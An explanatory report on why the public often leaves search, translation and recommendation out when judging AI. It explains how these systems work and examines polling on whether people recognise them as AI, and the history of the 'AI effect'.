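# Public perception of AI's benefits: why search, translation and recommendation are often left out

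## Which everyday systems use machine learning, and what it means to discount them

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose name for computer systems that do tasks thought to need human intelligence. Since November 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, much of the public argument about AI has concerned systems that write text or make pictures. Web search, automatic translation, spam filters, navigation, and the software that picks the next film or song are products of the same field, and were in daily use long before that. More Americans are negative than positive about AI, possibly because they leave out much of what it already does for them. Whether that would be a mistake depends partly on what the older products are and how much of each one is AI.

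The term "artificial intelligence" does little to clarify which systems count. John McCarthy coined it in a grant proposal for a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth. Bender (2026), a linguist critical of the industry, argues in the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* that it was a marketing term from the start and has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. Her list of technologies now called AI includes protein-shape prediction, chess programs, translation, recommendation and face matching. Kelley, Yang and colleagues (2021) also found no consensus definition in the literature, and they deliberately gave none to the 10,005 people in eight countries they surveyed for *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic*.

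In machine learning, a program derives its behaviour from data instead of from rules written by hand. A programmer building a spam filter by hand might write a rule that blocks any message containing the word "lottery". With machine learning, people label a large number of emails as spam or not spam, a training procedure finds the combination of features that best separates the two groups, and the resulting model scores new mail. Some AI doesn't use machine learning. For example, early "expert systems" for medical diagnosis drew conclusions from rules that their builders had collected from doctors.

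Generative AI, which includes chatbots and image generators, is the part of machine learning that produces text, images, sound or video on request. Most machine learning applications that were in wide use before ChatGPT sort, score or match things that already exist. Translation is an exception, since translation programs have always produced text.

### Search: mostly designed by hand

Early search engines looked for pages containing the words in the query. In 1998 Brin and Page, in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, described a prototype called Google that also used the links between pages. Their measure, PageRank, treats a link as a kind of citation, and a citation from an important page is worth more. For a page A with links coming in from pages T1 to Tn, the formula is

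PR(A) = (1 − d) + d × [PR(T1)/C(T1) + … + PR(Tn)/C(Tn)]

where C(T) is the number of links going out of page T and d is a constant, usually 0.85. Suppose two pages link to A. One has a PageRank of 1 and two outgoing links, so it passes on 0.5. The other has a PageRank of 4 but forty outgoing links, so it passes on only 0.1. A's score is 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.6, or 0.66. Because every page's score depends on other pages' scores, the computer repeats the calculation over the whole web until the numbers settle. Brin and Page pictured the result as the chance of finding a "random surfer" on a given page, if the surfer keeps clicking links and now and then gets bored and starts somewhere else.

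This is not machine learning, even though the scores are computed from a lot of data. Two people wrote the formula, chose the value 0.85, and decided that words in larger or bolder type should count for more.

Learning came into Google first at the edges. In 2001, according to Dean, in *A decade in deep learning, and what's next*, the company used a simple statistical form of it to detect spam and suggest better spellings. Ranking, which decides the order of the results, was another matter, and there Microsoft moved sooner. Microsoft's *RankNet*, a retrospective by the researcher Chris Burges, explains how learned ranking works:

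- For each pairing of a query with a page, the system computes a list of numbers, each measuring the match in one way (whether a query word appears in the page's title, for instance).
- Human experts grade how relevant the page is to the query.
- In training, a neural network takes two pages for the same query, and the procedure nudges the network's parameters so that the better page's score rises and the worse page's score falls.
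- The trained network then scores pages for queries that no expert has graded.

Microsoft's search engine adopted a neural-network ranker in 2005. *MSN Search and Learning to Rank*, a blog post from June of that year, describes machine learning as already common in web ranking and only the neural network as unusual.

Google held back from machine-learned ranking for another decade. KDnuggets (2008), a data-mining newsletter, relayed an account from Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research, that the company had run a learned ranking model in parallel and got very similar results, but still used the formula its engineers had made by hand. They worried that the model might fail catastrophically on searches absent from its training data. RankBrain, launched in 2015, was the first deep learning system in Google's search engine (deep learning is machine learning with many-layered neural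 networks). Google's *How AI powers great search results* gives the example of a query about "the consumer at the highest level of a food chain", which RankBrain helps connect with "apex predator", although "consumer" usually means a shopper. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *After losing a pioneering leader, where is Google's AI search going?*, the head of search, Amit Singhal, even then hesitated to use such methods more widely because their workings were hard to inspect.

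Google then added BERT to its search engine in 2019. BERT is a language model that takes account of how the words in a query combine. Google's example is the query "can you get medicine for someone pharmacy". Earlier systems ignored "for someone" and mostly returned pages about filling a prescription. With BERT, the results are about collecting medicine for another person. At launch, BERT helped with one in ten English searches in the United States, according to The Express Tribune's *Google search gets smarter so queries don't have to*. Google later said BERT was used in almost every English query.

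Despite this history, Google's own engineers describe search as a mix of machine learning and hand-built parts. The U.S. Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), an exhibit in the government's antitrust case against the company, contains Kim's statement that engineers hand-craft almost every ranking signal apart from RankBrain and its successor DeepRank, so that they know what to fix when something breaks. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Navboost Is Not A Machine Learning System & More DOJ Leaks* quotes another engineer, Eric Lehman, who described the signal that records which results people click as "just a big table."

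But Kim's term "hand-crafting" covers a range of methods. At one extreme, an engineer looks at the data and picks a threshold by eye. For most signals, engineers collect page contents, clicks and human ratings and then fit a curve by regression, so the numbers come from data. By the definition given above, many of the hand-crafted signals therefore contain a little machine learning. Whether Google Search "is AI" does not have a yes-or-no answer, and a user who says no is not simply misinformed.

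### Recommendation: borrowing other people's taste

A recommender system predicts what a user will want and orders products, songs, films or posts accordingly. The example Bender cites dates from 1992. The classic method, collaborative filtering, needs no description of the films at all, only a record of who liked what. Suppose four people have rated films from 1 to 5, and Nadia has not yet seen film D:

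| | Film A | Film B | Film C | Film D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 5 | 1 | 4 | ? |
| Tom | 5 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Priya | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Leo | 1 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

The program begins by measuring how far each person's ratings lie from Nadia's on the films they have in common. Tom differs by 1 point in total, Priya by 2 and Leo by 10. It then gives each person a weight that shrinks with distance, say 1 divided by (1 + distance), so that Tom counts for 1/2, Priya for 1/3 and Leo for 1/11. The prediction is the weighted average of their ratings of film D:

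(5 × 1/2 + 4 × 1/3 + 1 × 1/11) ÷ (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/11) ≈ 4.2

A plain average of the three ratings would be 3.3. The difference comes from Leo, whose low rating has little weight because his tastes are opposite to Nadia's.

Nobody entered what kind of film D is or what Nadia likes, so in that sense the program learns from data. Yet the arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand. Large services fit models with a great many parameters to records of what people watched, skipped or bought, but a small shop's "customers also bought" list may be no more sophisticated than the table.

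### Translation, and where the chatbot's design came from

Machine translation has used machine learning for longer than search has. Older programs analysed sentences using grammatical rules written by linguists. Statistical translation, for which Bender cites work from 1993, replaced the rules with probabilities drawn from large collections of human translations. A phrase-based system breaks a sentence into short stretches of words, finds likely translations for each, and chooses a combination that reads fluently. It judges fluency by how often words and short phrases occur together in ordinary text. Google Translate used statistical translation from its launch in 2006. Its first language pair was Arabic and English, according to Hespell (2023) in *Our 10 biggest AI moments so far*.

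In 2016 Google switched its translation system to neural networks. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) describes a network in three parts. An encoder turns the source sentence into lists of numbers, one list for each word or piece of a word. A decoder produces the translation one piece at a time. An attention component between them determines which parts of the source matter most for the next piece. Human judges found about 60% fewer errors on average in the new system's output than in the phrase-based system's. The test used simple, isolated sentences, so the figure can't be assumed to hold for a contract or a poem.

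That network still had to process the words of a sentence one at a time, which made training slow. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the sequential processing and kept the attention. Their design, the transformer, compares every word in a sentence with every other word, converts the comparisons into weights that add up to one, and represents each word as a weighted mixture of the rest. Training is much faster because a computer can do this for all the words at once. The main experiments tested translation from English into German and French. On the German test, the transformer scored 28.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, against 26.3 for the best version of Google's 2016 system, and its training took roughly an eighth of the computation.

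Today's chatbots descend from that translation program. The T in both BERT and ChatGPT stands for transformer. A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, is a very large transformer trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word. It writes an answer the way the 2017 decoder wrote German, one piece at a time, with each piece depending on those before it. This makes it hard to separate useful old machine learning cleanly from dubious new generative AI on technical grounds.

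The products have since added the newer models. In December 2025 Google introduced text translation built with Gemini, its family of large language models, to handle idioms such as "stealing my thunder" better. The first release covered the United States and India, and translation between English and nearly 20 languages. Slator's *Google Updates Translate with AI-Powered Context and Interactive Features* (2026) reports a further Gemini update in February 2026 that made the app more like an assistant. By April, Gemini models were part of what runs the service, according to Yao's *Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate* (2026), and by her figures the service handles about a trillion words a month for more than a billion users. Translate supports almost 250 languages, and none of these announcements gives the share of translations that Gemini produces, so they don't show that the whole product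 now runs on a large language model.

Search has moved in the same direction, though the evidence on ranking is older. The U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025) describes Google as rethinking its search system "from the ground-up", with large language models in a more prominent role. Nayak also confirmed that Google still used PageRank, a formula from 1998, as one factor in judging a page's quality, so the formula and a transformer were both contributing to the same list of links. Yao also mentions that people now translate slang through AI Mode, the part of Google Search that answers like a chatbot.

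### A legal definition that also struggles

Legislators might be expected to settle what AI is, even if engineers and critics cannot agree, because companies need to know which rules apply to them. The European Union's AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy, may adapt after release, and "infers" from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions, recommendations, decisions or content, that can affect something physical or digital outside the system. The word "infers" is the most important part of the definition because it is meant to exclude software that only carries out rules written entirely by people.

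The EU's definition of an AI system matters to companies because fines for prohibited uses of AI run up to 7% of worldwide turnover. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), a legal commentary, describes much debate and lobbying over the wording and finds that many questions remain open. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) use examples to address some of them. A spam filter trained on labelled emails is an AI system, but a program that forecasts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average is not, even though the guidelines acknowledge that such programs may technically count as machine learning. Recommender systems may or may not qualify, depending on whether they adapt to users and large-scale data or follow fixed rules.

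Other cases are harder to classify. The guidelines exclude a chess program that uses minimax, a method of searching through possible moves and replies, yet they also list search methods among the techniques that make something AI. They exclude systems that speed up or approximate well-established methods such as linear or logistic regression, so it is unclear whether something like Google's regression-fitted signals would count. They also treat many years of use as a possible sign that a system does no more than "basic data processing". Under that test, a technique can stop counting as AI partly because it is old, which is close to what critics of public opinion accuse the public of doing.

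The Commission says in its non-binding guidelines that an exhaustive list of what does and does not count as AI is impossible. A survey respondent can therefore reasonably be unsure whether a shop's recommendations are AI.

### Three places where a benefit can drop out

Suppose Marta, a Polish speaker who reads little German, has moved to Vienna and gets a letter from her landlord. She points her phone at it, and a translation app shows her in Polish that the heating will be off on Thursday. A few weeks later, a pollster asks her whether AI does more good or more harm. Three steps are needed for the translation to count in AI's favour in her answer.

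The first is recognition, which means knowing or believing that the app uses AI. If Marta thinks of it as a fast dictionary, she cannot count the letter in her answer. She might also leave it out despite knowing how the app works, because she thinks "AI" properly means a machine one can talk to. Under the European definition, she would be wrong to exclude a neural translation app but right to exclude a program that predicts a shop's sales from past averages.

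The next step is credit, which means attributing the benefit to the AI in the product rather than to the whole product, the company, or oneself. Marta may know that the app uses a language model and still feel grateful to Google, or pleased with her own resourcefulness. Low credit can also be accurate, because the benefit may have been small. If a neighbour would have read her the letter in two minutes, the app saved her two minutes and perhaps some embarrassment. If the app got the day wrong, it did her harm. Anyone who claims that people give AI too little credit therefore has to estimate the size of the benefit separately first.

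The remaining question is how much weight the benefit carries in Marta's overall judgement. She may recognise the AI, credit it, and still answer "more harm". The word may have made her think of a chatbot and not the letter, or she may have thought of the letter and weighed it against the work that translators she knows are losing. She gives the pollster the same answer in both cases, but she has overlooked the benefit only in the first. She may also have taken the question to be about AI's future. She will still have the app whatever happens to AI next, so she has some reason to leave it out when deciding whether to welcome more AI.

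Each of the three failures should affect people's answers differently. If the problem is recognition, telling people which products use AI should change their general opinion of it. If it is credit, people who know that the app uses AI should rate the app highly but AI's share in it low. If it is weight, they should say that AI does good in translation and still judge AI as a whole poorly. A 2018 pilot with 1,300 Americans provides a little evidence on the first. Kelley and colleagues gave some respondents a definition of AI and others none, and both groups answered later questions in much the same way. This is only slight evidence against the idea that opinion depends on what people think the word covers, because giving a general definition is very different from reminding Marta of her letter.

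The steps do not always happen in this order. Someone who already dislikes AI may think less of a product after learning that it uses AI. Telling Marta that her translation app uses machine learning could lower her opinion of the app without changing her opinion of AI.

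## How many people recognise everyday systems as AI

Since 2018, several polling organisations, most of them American, have tried to measure how many people recognise the AI in everyday products such as translation apps. Their figures range from about a third of adults to about three-quarters, depending on the product and, to a surprising degree, on how the question was asked. Nearly all the fieldwork on particular products was done before 2025, among people who had not yet encountered ChatGPT or were only getting used to it, so the results are best treated as historical.

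### Ticking products on a list

The earliest careful test is in *General attitudes toward AI*, part of a 2019 report by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group. In 2018 they showed 2,000 American adults a list of ten products and asked which, if any, used AI, automation, machine learning or robotics. Each respondent saw only one of these terms, chosen at random. Zhang and Dafoe left the terms undefined to learn what people took them to mean. They judged that every product used AI or machine learning, so a fully informed person given the term "AI" could have ticked all ten.

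Among respondents shown the term "AI", 64% ticked social robots, 63% virtual assistants such as Siri, 56% driverless cars, 55% smart speakers and 54% autonomous drones. Fewer than half ticked Google Search, Google Translate, Facebook photo tagging, or Netflix and Amazon recommendations. Respondents were more likely to tick products that talk or move by themselves than software that returns a list, a label or a paragraph. How much machine learning a product contained seems to have mattered less. Google Translate had used a neural network for two years by then, so leaving it unticked was clearly a mistake. Leaving Google Search unticked was less of a mistake, because engineers still built much of its ranking by hand.

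Only about 500 people saw each term, so the sampling error is four or five points either way, and the 54% and 55% are hard to distinguish from half. A bigger difficulty is that a blank box can mean "no", "I don't know" or "I stopped reading". GovAI interprets the blanks as a belief that the product does not use AI, but its own data are a reason for caution. Of the people who saw the term "robotics", only 62% ticked social robots and 68% ticked industrial robots, though hardly anyone can have believed that industrial robots do not use robotics.

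This affects the size of the other figures. Suppose a third of respondents would have left any given box blank whatever they believed. If 40% of all respondents ticked a product, they would make up about 60% of those who were really answering. A product could therefore be ticked by fewer than half of respondents even though most people thought it used AI. On the same assumption, the 63% for virtual assistants was close to the maximum possible score of 67%.

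Haste seems to account for many of the unticked boxes. An equation in GovAI's *Appendix C* predicts the number of ticks from the time a person took over the whole survey. For someone given the term "AI", it predicts about 3.2 ticks out of ten if they finished in five minutes and about 5.4 if they took 13 minutes, the median. Taking longer than that adds almost nothing. People who know little about technology may also hurry through questions about it, so the equation does not prove that haste alone left the boxes unticked. Haste also can't easily explain why respondents ticked Siri more often than Google Translate on the same list.

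The randomly assigned term changed how many people ticked the box for every product except social robots, nine of the ten in all. People who saw "automation" ticked about one more product on average than those who saw "AI", after adjusting for respondents' speed. Apparently, some people who would not have called a product AI would have called it automated. They had noticed that a machine was doing something for them but had a different word for it, which is a milder failure of recognition than not noticing at all.

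People who saw "machine learning" ticked about as many products as people who saw "AI", which is surprising because few of them can have known the phrase. In Britain, only 9% of the public had heard of it in 2017, according to an Ipsos MORI survey for the Royal Society that GovAI cites. If Americans were similarly unfamiliar with it, many respondents were guessing what it meant, and some of those who saw "AI" were probably guessing too. The British figure also reflects vocabulary, since a person can know that an email program gets better at catching spam as people report it without having heard the term for this.

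Zhang and Dafoe offer another possible explanation, the AI effect, which is the tendency to stop calling a capability AI once it becomes ordinary. Their survey could not test this because they asked each person only once.

### What a multiple-choice score is worth

The Pew Research Center, a polling organisation in Washington, gave 11,004 American adults a quiz in December 2022, within three weeks of ChatGPT's release. Pew recruits its panel from randomly drawn home addresses, so nearly every adult has some chance of selection. Each of the six questions named an activity, such as using email, and offered four features, one of which used AI. The email options were marking a message as read once the user opens it, scheduling a message for later, sorting messages by date, and classifying a message as spam. Respondents could also choose "not sure".

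The first three columns below come from the published results in Pew Research Center (2023). The last applies a standard correction for lucky guesses.

| Correct answer | Right | Wrong | Not sure | Right, corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness tracker that analyses exercise and sleep | 68% | 10% | 22% | 65% |
| Chatbot that answers customers' questions | 65% | 14% | 20% | 60% |
| Product recommendations based on past purchases | 64% | 15% | 20% | 59% |
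| Security camera that reports an unrecognised person | 62% | 16% | 21% | 57% |
| Playlist recommendation | 57% | 22% | 21% | 50% |
| Classifying an email as spam | 51% | 22% | 27% | 44% |

The simplest correction for guessing assumes that everyone who does not know the answer picks one of the four options at random. If K is the share who know, the share who answer correctly is K + (1 − K)/4. On the spam question, 51% answered correctly, which makes K about 0.35. So only about 35% of Americans may have known that spam filters use AI.

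In the survey, 51% of respondents chose the right answer, 22% chose a wrong one and 27% said they weren't sure. Some of the 51% may have guessed. Blind guessers pick a wrong option three times as often as the right one, so 22% wrong answers imply about 7% lucky guesses. The 27% who said they weren't sure didn't guess, so they don't affect this estimate. Subtracting the lucky guesses from the 51% leaves about 44% who knew the answer.

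Some of the people who answered the spam question wrongly don't seem to have been guessing at random. On that question, 13% chose the scheduled email, against 5% and 4% for the other two wrong options. A program that sends a message while its owner is asleep can look a little clever, and some people probably believed that it was AI. People with a definite wrong belief have no chance of guessing correctly, so a correction that treats every wrong answer as a random guess subtracts too much. The true figure would then lie between the corrected 44% and the uncorrected 51%.

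A more serious weakness, which arithmetic can't remove, is that respondents know from the question that one of the four features uses AI and only have to find it. Someone who had never thought of a spam filter as AI could compare it with sorting by date and reasonably conclude that the filter must be the one. She would not have thought of the spam filter unprompted if a pollster had asked what AI had done for her lately.

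A YouGov poll from August 2023 suggests how much the other answer options can affect whether people recognise a technology as AI. YouGov asked 1,000 American adult citizens whether each of ten technologies was an example of AI, and two of its descriptions match Pew's almost word for word. The fitness tracker was the easiest item in Pew's quiz, at 68%, but came last in YouGov's poll, at 46%, when respondents judged it by itself. Pew had listed it with an under-the-tongue thermometer, a home COVID test and a device that clips on a finger to measure blood oxygen, which made a tracker that interprets a night's sleep the obvious choice.

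The polls also differ in that YouGov's respondents had volunteered for its panel, and eight months of news about ChatGPT had passed between the two. The share who recognised a customer-service chatbot as AI rose from 65% to 76% in that time. People may have come to associate AI more with systems that converse and less with devices that measure, and the change of format may have had little effect on the results. The polls share only two items, too few to separate these explanations. Under either one, the 68% for fitness trackers is a poor guide to how many people think of their own tracker as AI.

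YouGov's format has the opposite weakness, because someone who calls every gadget AI would get every answer right. All ten of its examples could count as AI, as could all ten of Zhang and Dafoe's. The 69% who said yes to a self-driving car and the 63% who said yes to software that helps doctors interpret medical images include an unknown number of such people. Pew can identify some of them from its wrong options. For instance, 8% of its respondents picked a thermostat that the owner programs to change the temperature at set times. A list that mixed AI products with ordinary ones and asked for a separate yes or no on each would avoid both problems.

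Pew found that only 30% of adults answered all six questions correctly, while 31% got two or fewer right. If each person's chance of answering one question correctly had been unrelated to their chances on the others, only about 5% would have got all six right. The correct answers therefore tended to come from the same people. Many Americans seem to have had a general idea of what AI does and applied it to fitness trackers and playlists alike, while many others had no such idea.

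In Pew Research Center's *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities*, 53% of people with a postgraduate degree answered every question correctly, compared with 14% of those who had not gone beyond high school. So did 38% of people online "almost constantly", but only 6% of those online about once a day or less. Age made a large difference on some products. For example, 65% of adults under 30 knew that playlist recommendations use AI, compared with 39% of those aged 65 or over. Republicans and Democrats did equally well. Men outscored women, 38% to 23%, but women chose "not sure" more often on every question, so some of that gap may be due to men being more willing to guess.

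No follow-up to the quiz has been published. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026, and the closest questions it has released are about devices at home. Pew told people with a doorbell that some doorbells use AI to recognise a person or a package, and asked whether theirs did. 27% said yes and only 4% were unsure. For vacuum cleaners, 14% said yes, and for thermostats, 13%. Because Pew explained where the AI is, the answers measure what people own (or think they own), not whether they would have recognised it as AI themselves.

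Answers to the older questions would be harder to interpret today. In the same survey, 60% of adults said they sometimes read the AI summaries at the top of search results. Someone who now says that Google Search uses AI may well be thinking of these labelled summaries, and may know no more than people did in 2018 about how Google ranks the links below them.

### Using a product and reporting that one used AI

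The most quoted figure on recognition comes from a survey of 3,975 American adults that Gallup and Telescope, a technology nonprofit, conducted between November 26 and December 4, 2024. They asked people whether they had used an AI-enabled product in the past week, and which of six common kinds of product they had used. Gallup (2025) reports that 36% said they had used an AI-enabled product, while 99% had used at least one of the six. The press release concluded that almost two-thirds of Americans use such products without being aware of it. The sample came from a panel that Gallup recruits at random, and the margin of error is 2.6 points, so the gap is too large to be explained by sampling error.

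The 99% figure is based on six kinds of product, which Axios' *Nearly all Americans use AI, though most dislike it, poll shows* (2025) lists as navigation apps, virtual assistants, streaming services, social media, shopping websites and weather apps. The survey defined AI as "computer systems able to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence," according to Tech Brew's *Many Americans may not be aware they're using AI* (2025).

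Weather apps are the weakest example of everyday AI. They mainly display other people's forecasts, which have traditionally come from simulating the physics of the atmosphere. Machine-learned forecasts were still new in 2024. Shopping websites use machine learning for recommendations, but people also visit them for other things. Pew's quiz counted a shop's record of past purchases and its stored delivery addresses as wrong answers, because neither needs AI. By Gallup's count, someone who logs in to reorder printer ink and ignores the suggestions has used a product with AI in it, but it is hard to call them unaware if they say they didn't use AI that week.

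An older poll shows how much the total depends on which products are listed. In the autumn of 2017 Gallup and Northeastern University surveyed 3,297 adults by post and found that 85% used at least one of six products with AI in them. Navigation apps, which 84% used, accounted for nearly all of that total. The rise to 99% in the 2024 poll may reflect some growth in use, but Gallup had also replaced ride-sharing apps, smart-home devices and home assistants such as Alexa, each used by a third of Americans or fewer, with weather apps, shopping sites and social media, which almost everybody uses.

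The gap would be smaller, but would still exist, if fewer products were counted as AI. Streaming services are a fair test because their recommendations are a standard use of machine learning. In 2017, 72% of Americans already used these services, twice the share who reported using anything with AI in it in 2024. Some viewers only watch what they came for, but many others must have used a recommender system without counting it as AI.

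Gallup also asked whether people knew that specific products use AI. Most respondents knew that assistants like Siri and Alexa do, but fewer knew that map, weather and streaming apps do (Jones, 2025, *Most people don't know they're using AI in their everyday apps*). Zhang and Dafoe found the same order six years earlier, with people recognising AI more often in products that talk. The Gallup researcher Ellyn Maese told Axios that people are confused about where an ordinary computer program ends and AI begins, a boundary that engineers and European regulators also have trouble with.

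Some of the 36% must have had products other than ChatGPT in mind. *Artificial intelligence in daily life* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports that a third of American adults had ever used a chatbot as of August 2024. The share who used one in any given week must have been well below that, so a fair number of people were counting some other product as AI, even if most people counted only a few.

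Calling the remaining 63% "unaware" also groups people who were wrong with people who were unsure. On each question in Pew's quiz, between 20% and 27% chose "not sure", and on every question except the playlist one, they clearly outnumbered those who chose a wrong option. The same uncertainty exists outside the United States. *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a global study by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, found that 66% of people intentionally use AI regularly, yet about half feel that they don't understand AI or when and how it is used. Someone who can't tell whether a translation app uses AI has no reason to mention it when a pollster asks about AI.

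### How often people think they meet AI

Pew has also asked Americans how often they think they interact with AI. In August 2024, 27% said several times a day or more, and 43% said less often than several times a week. Of the AI experts Pew surveyed, 79% thought that people in the United States interact with AI at least several times a day. McClain and colleagues interpret the difference as a sign that the public encounters AI more often than it reports.

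That is probably true, but the 52-point difference doesn't measure by how much, because members of the public answered for themselves and the experts answered for people in general. Suppose that 60% of Americans encounter AI several times a day. Well-informed experts might all choose "several times a day", while only 60% of the public would choose it if everyone answered accurately. There would be a 40-point gap even though nobody had made a mistake. The experts' answers are also estimates, since nobody had counted encounters.

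Pew's quiz gives a rough estimate of how much of the gap comes from poor recognition. In December 2022, 44% of people who got all six questions right said they interacted with AI at least several times a day, compared with 12% of those who got two or fewer right. If all Americans had answered as the top scorers did, the overall share would have risen from about 28% to 44%, closing less than a third of the gap with the experts' 79%. The top scorers also spent more time online, so they probably did encounter more AI, in which case recognition would explain even less of the gap. More than half of the people who knew that spam filters and playlists use AI still did not say they interacted with it several times a day, which may be because they didn't think of having their spam filtered as an interaction.

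Pew has asked the same question five times. The last column shows answers to a separate question about how much people had heard or read about AI.

| Survey | Interact several times a day or more | Interact less than several times a week | Have heard "a lot" about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 28% | 44% | 26% |
| February 2024 | 22% | 50% | no result |
| August 2024 | 27% | 43% | 40% |
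| June 2025 | 31% | 38% | 47% |
| February 2026 | 36% | 34% | 48% |

(The 28% is the sum of two rounded figures, and Pew's own text gives 27%.)

Surprisingly, the share of people who reported frequent contact with AI fell by five or six points to 22%, even though ChatGPT had been out for over a year and the older products were still available. The first two surveys each had over 10,000 respondents, and with a margin of error of about 1.5 points, the drop is too large to be explained by sampling error.

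A change in what people meant by "AI" is a plausible explanation, but it can be only partly right. Someone who counted voice assistants and playlists as AI in 2022 might by 2024 have taken the word to mean ChatGPT and answered "less often" because she didn't use it. Pew found that 23% of adults had ever used ChatGPT in February and March 2024. Two years later, about a third of chatbot users were using one several times a day. If the share was the same in 2024, and it was probably lower, then about 8% of adults were using ChatGPT that often. The other 14% or so who reported frequent contact with AI must have had something else in mind. So the older, broader meaning was still in use, though perhaps less widely.

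Another explanation is what respondents read before the question about contact with AI. In December 2022, that question came soon after one that introduced AI as something designed to learn human tasks, "for instance recognizing speech or pictures", and asked how much people had heard about it. A person who has just read that AI recognises speech may remember dictating a text message. Pew used the same introduction in August 2024 and June 2025. It has no February 2024 result for the question containing the introduction, so respondents to that survey had apparently not seen it. Pew Research Center (2024) lists the contact question directly before several on programs that generate text and images. Another release shows that the same survey asked about ChatGPT, but Pew Research Center (2024) does not show whether those questions came before or after the contact question. The low figure therefore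 comes from the only survey before 2026 in which respondents apparently had no reminder that AI includes more than chatbots.

Two facts count against this. In the 2018 pilot by Kelley and colleagues, defining AI made little difference to later answers, although the definition may have been less concrete than a mention of speech and pictures. By February 2026 Pew had dropped the introduction, and it asked about contact with AI immediately after asking what type of AI first came to mind, a question that drew more mentions of chatbots than of anything else. The share reporting frequent contact was still the highest so far, but by then people were encountering far more products labelled as AI, which could have outweighed the loss of the reminder.

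To separate the two explanations, Pew would have to show the old introduction to a random half of its respondents and compare the two halves' answers. Without that experiment, the dip is weak evidence that people had come to associate the word "AI" mainly with chatbots.

GovAI's review of opinion research, *What does the public think about AI*, links the growth in awareness since then to people knowingly using AI tools on a large scale for the first time. Chatbot use explains some of the increase, but not all of the interaction with AI that people report. Pew Research Center found that in February 2026, 16% of adults used a chatbot several times a day or more, while 36% reported interacting with AI that often. At least 20% of adults must therefore have counted other products, either alone or together with less frequent chatbot use. Pew did not ask which products these were. They could be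 spam filters and playlists, but they could equally be the AI summaries that most Americans now read above their search results.

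## Why working applications stop being called AI

Zhang and Dafoe suggested the AI effect as one possible reason why so few Americans said that Google Translate uses AI. AI researchers have complained about this effect for half a century. If it happened to translation and spam filtering, the public once thought of them as AI and later stopped. But the public may never have thought of them as AI. It is hard to tell which happened, because most of the evidence comes from researchers talking about their own field.

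### Who said it first, and about what

The saying "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore" is usually attributed to John McCarthy. In *Quote*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, O'Toole (2024) could find no such attribution earlier than October 2011, when the computer scientist Bertrand Meyer credited McCarthy with the saying after McCarthy's death. Three well-known books on AI have since repeated the attribution, and all three cite the same 2012 article.

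The idea that applications stop being called AI once they work dates back to at least 1971. That year, the British AI researcher Donald Michie credited Bertram Raphael with calling AI a collective name for problems that nobody yet knew how to solve properly by computer. According to O'Toole's timeline, the saying "If it works, it isn't AI" was circulating anonymously by 1984.

The most quoted version, "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet", comes from Douglas Hofstadter's 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, which attributes it to the computer scientist Larry Tesler. But Tesler writes in the *CV* on his website that what he actually said, in about 1970, was "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet." He was talking about human pride. People who think intelligence is what makes humans special have to deny that anything a machine or an animal can do requires intelligence.

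These remarks make different points, though they are often quoted as if they made one. Raphael was describing a research agenda in which a field that studies unsolved problems hands over the solved ones, which isn't unfair to the field. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, came closer to complaining. Wikipedia's *AI effect* quotes her on the "odd paradox" that successful programs became "silent partners" in whatever field used them, while AI researchers kept only the problems they had not solved. The philosopher Nick Bostrom told CNN in 2006 that technologies often lose the AI label once they are common and useful. Of these remarks, his applies most directly to translation apps.

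### Deep Blue and the loss of mystery

In May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Many commentators said the machine had no intelligence because it only searched "blindly" through millions of possible sequences of moves. According to American Heritage, most people eventually saw the win only as a sign that a large number of calculations was enough to play chess.

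McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, thought this was a bad argument because any real explanation of intelligence must end in parts that are not intelligent, such as single neurons. Suppose a grandmaster chooses moves by comparing the board with 10,000 positions studied in the past. The grandmaster is unaware of the comparisons, so the right move "just occurs" and we call it insight. If a computer did the same, we could watch it make all 10,000 comparisons, and we would call it blind. The roboticist Rodney Brooks similarly said in 2002 that people dismiss each piece of intelligence as mere computation once somebody has worked it out.

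One move in the match shows how mystery can make a machine seem more intelligent. Deep Blue made an illogical sacrifice, and Kasparov could not tell whether a human had interfered or the machine had shown creativity. According to Science History Institute's *Thinking Machines*, the doubt unsettled him and contributed to the blunder that lost him the match. Long afterwards, Deep Blue engineer Murray Campbell revealed that the move was a glitch. The example is imperfect because his explanation exposed a mistake as well as a mechanism.

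AI researchers had their own doubts about Deep Blue, but mostly for other reasons. McDermott thought it was too narrow, because it could win a game of chess but could not recognise a chess piece or talk about the game afterwards. He called it "a little bit" intelligent. In *AI as Sport*, McCarthy (1997) was disappointed with what the work had taught anyone. Human players consider only the promising moves, and often divide the board into regions and think about each separately. Early chess programs also discarded unpromising moves without examining them, but programmers largely gave this up around 1969 because checking every move won more games. The programs of 1997 spent most of their time rejecting the same moves millions of times. McCarthy compared computer chess to a genetics focused on breeding fruit flies for racing: "We would have some science, but mainly we would have very fast fruit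 flies." He wanted tournaments to severely limit computing power, so that programmers would need better ideas to win.

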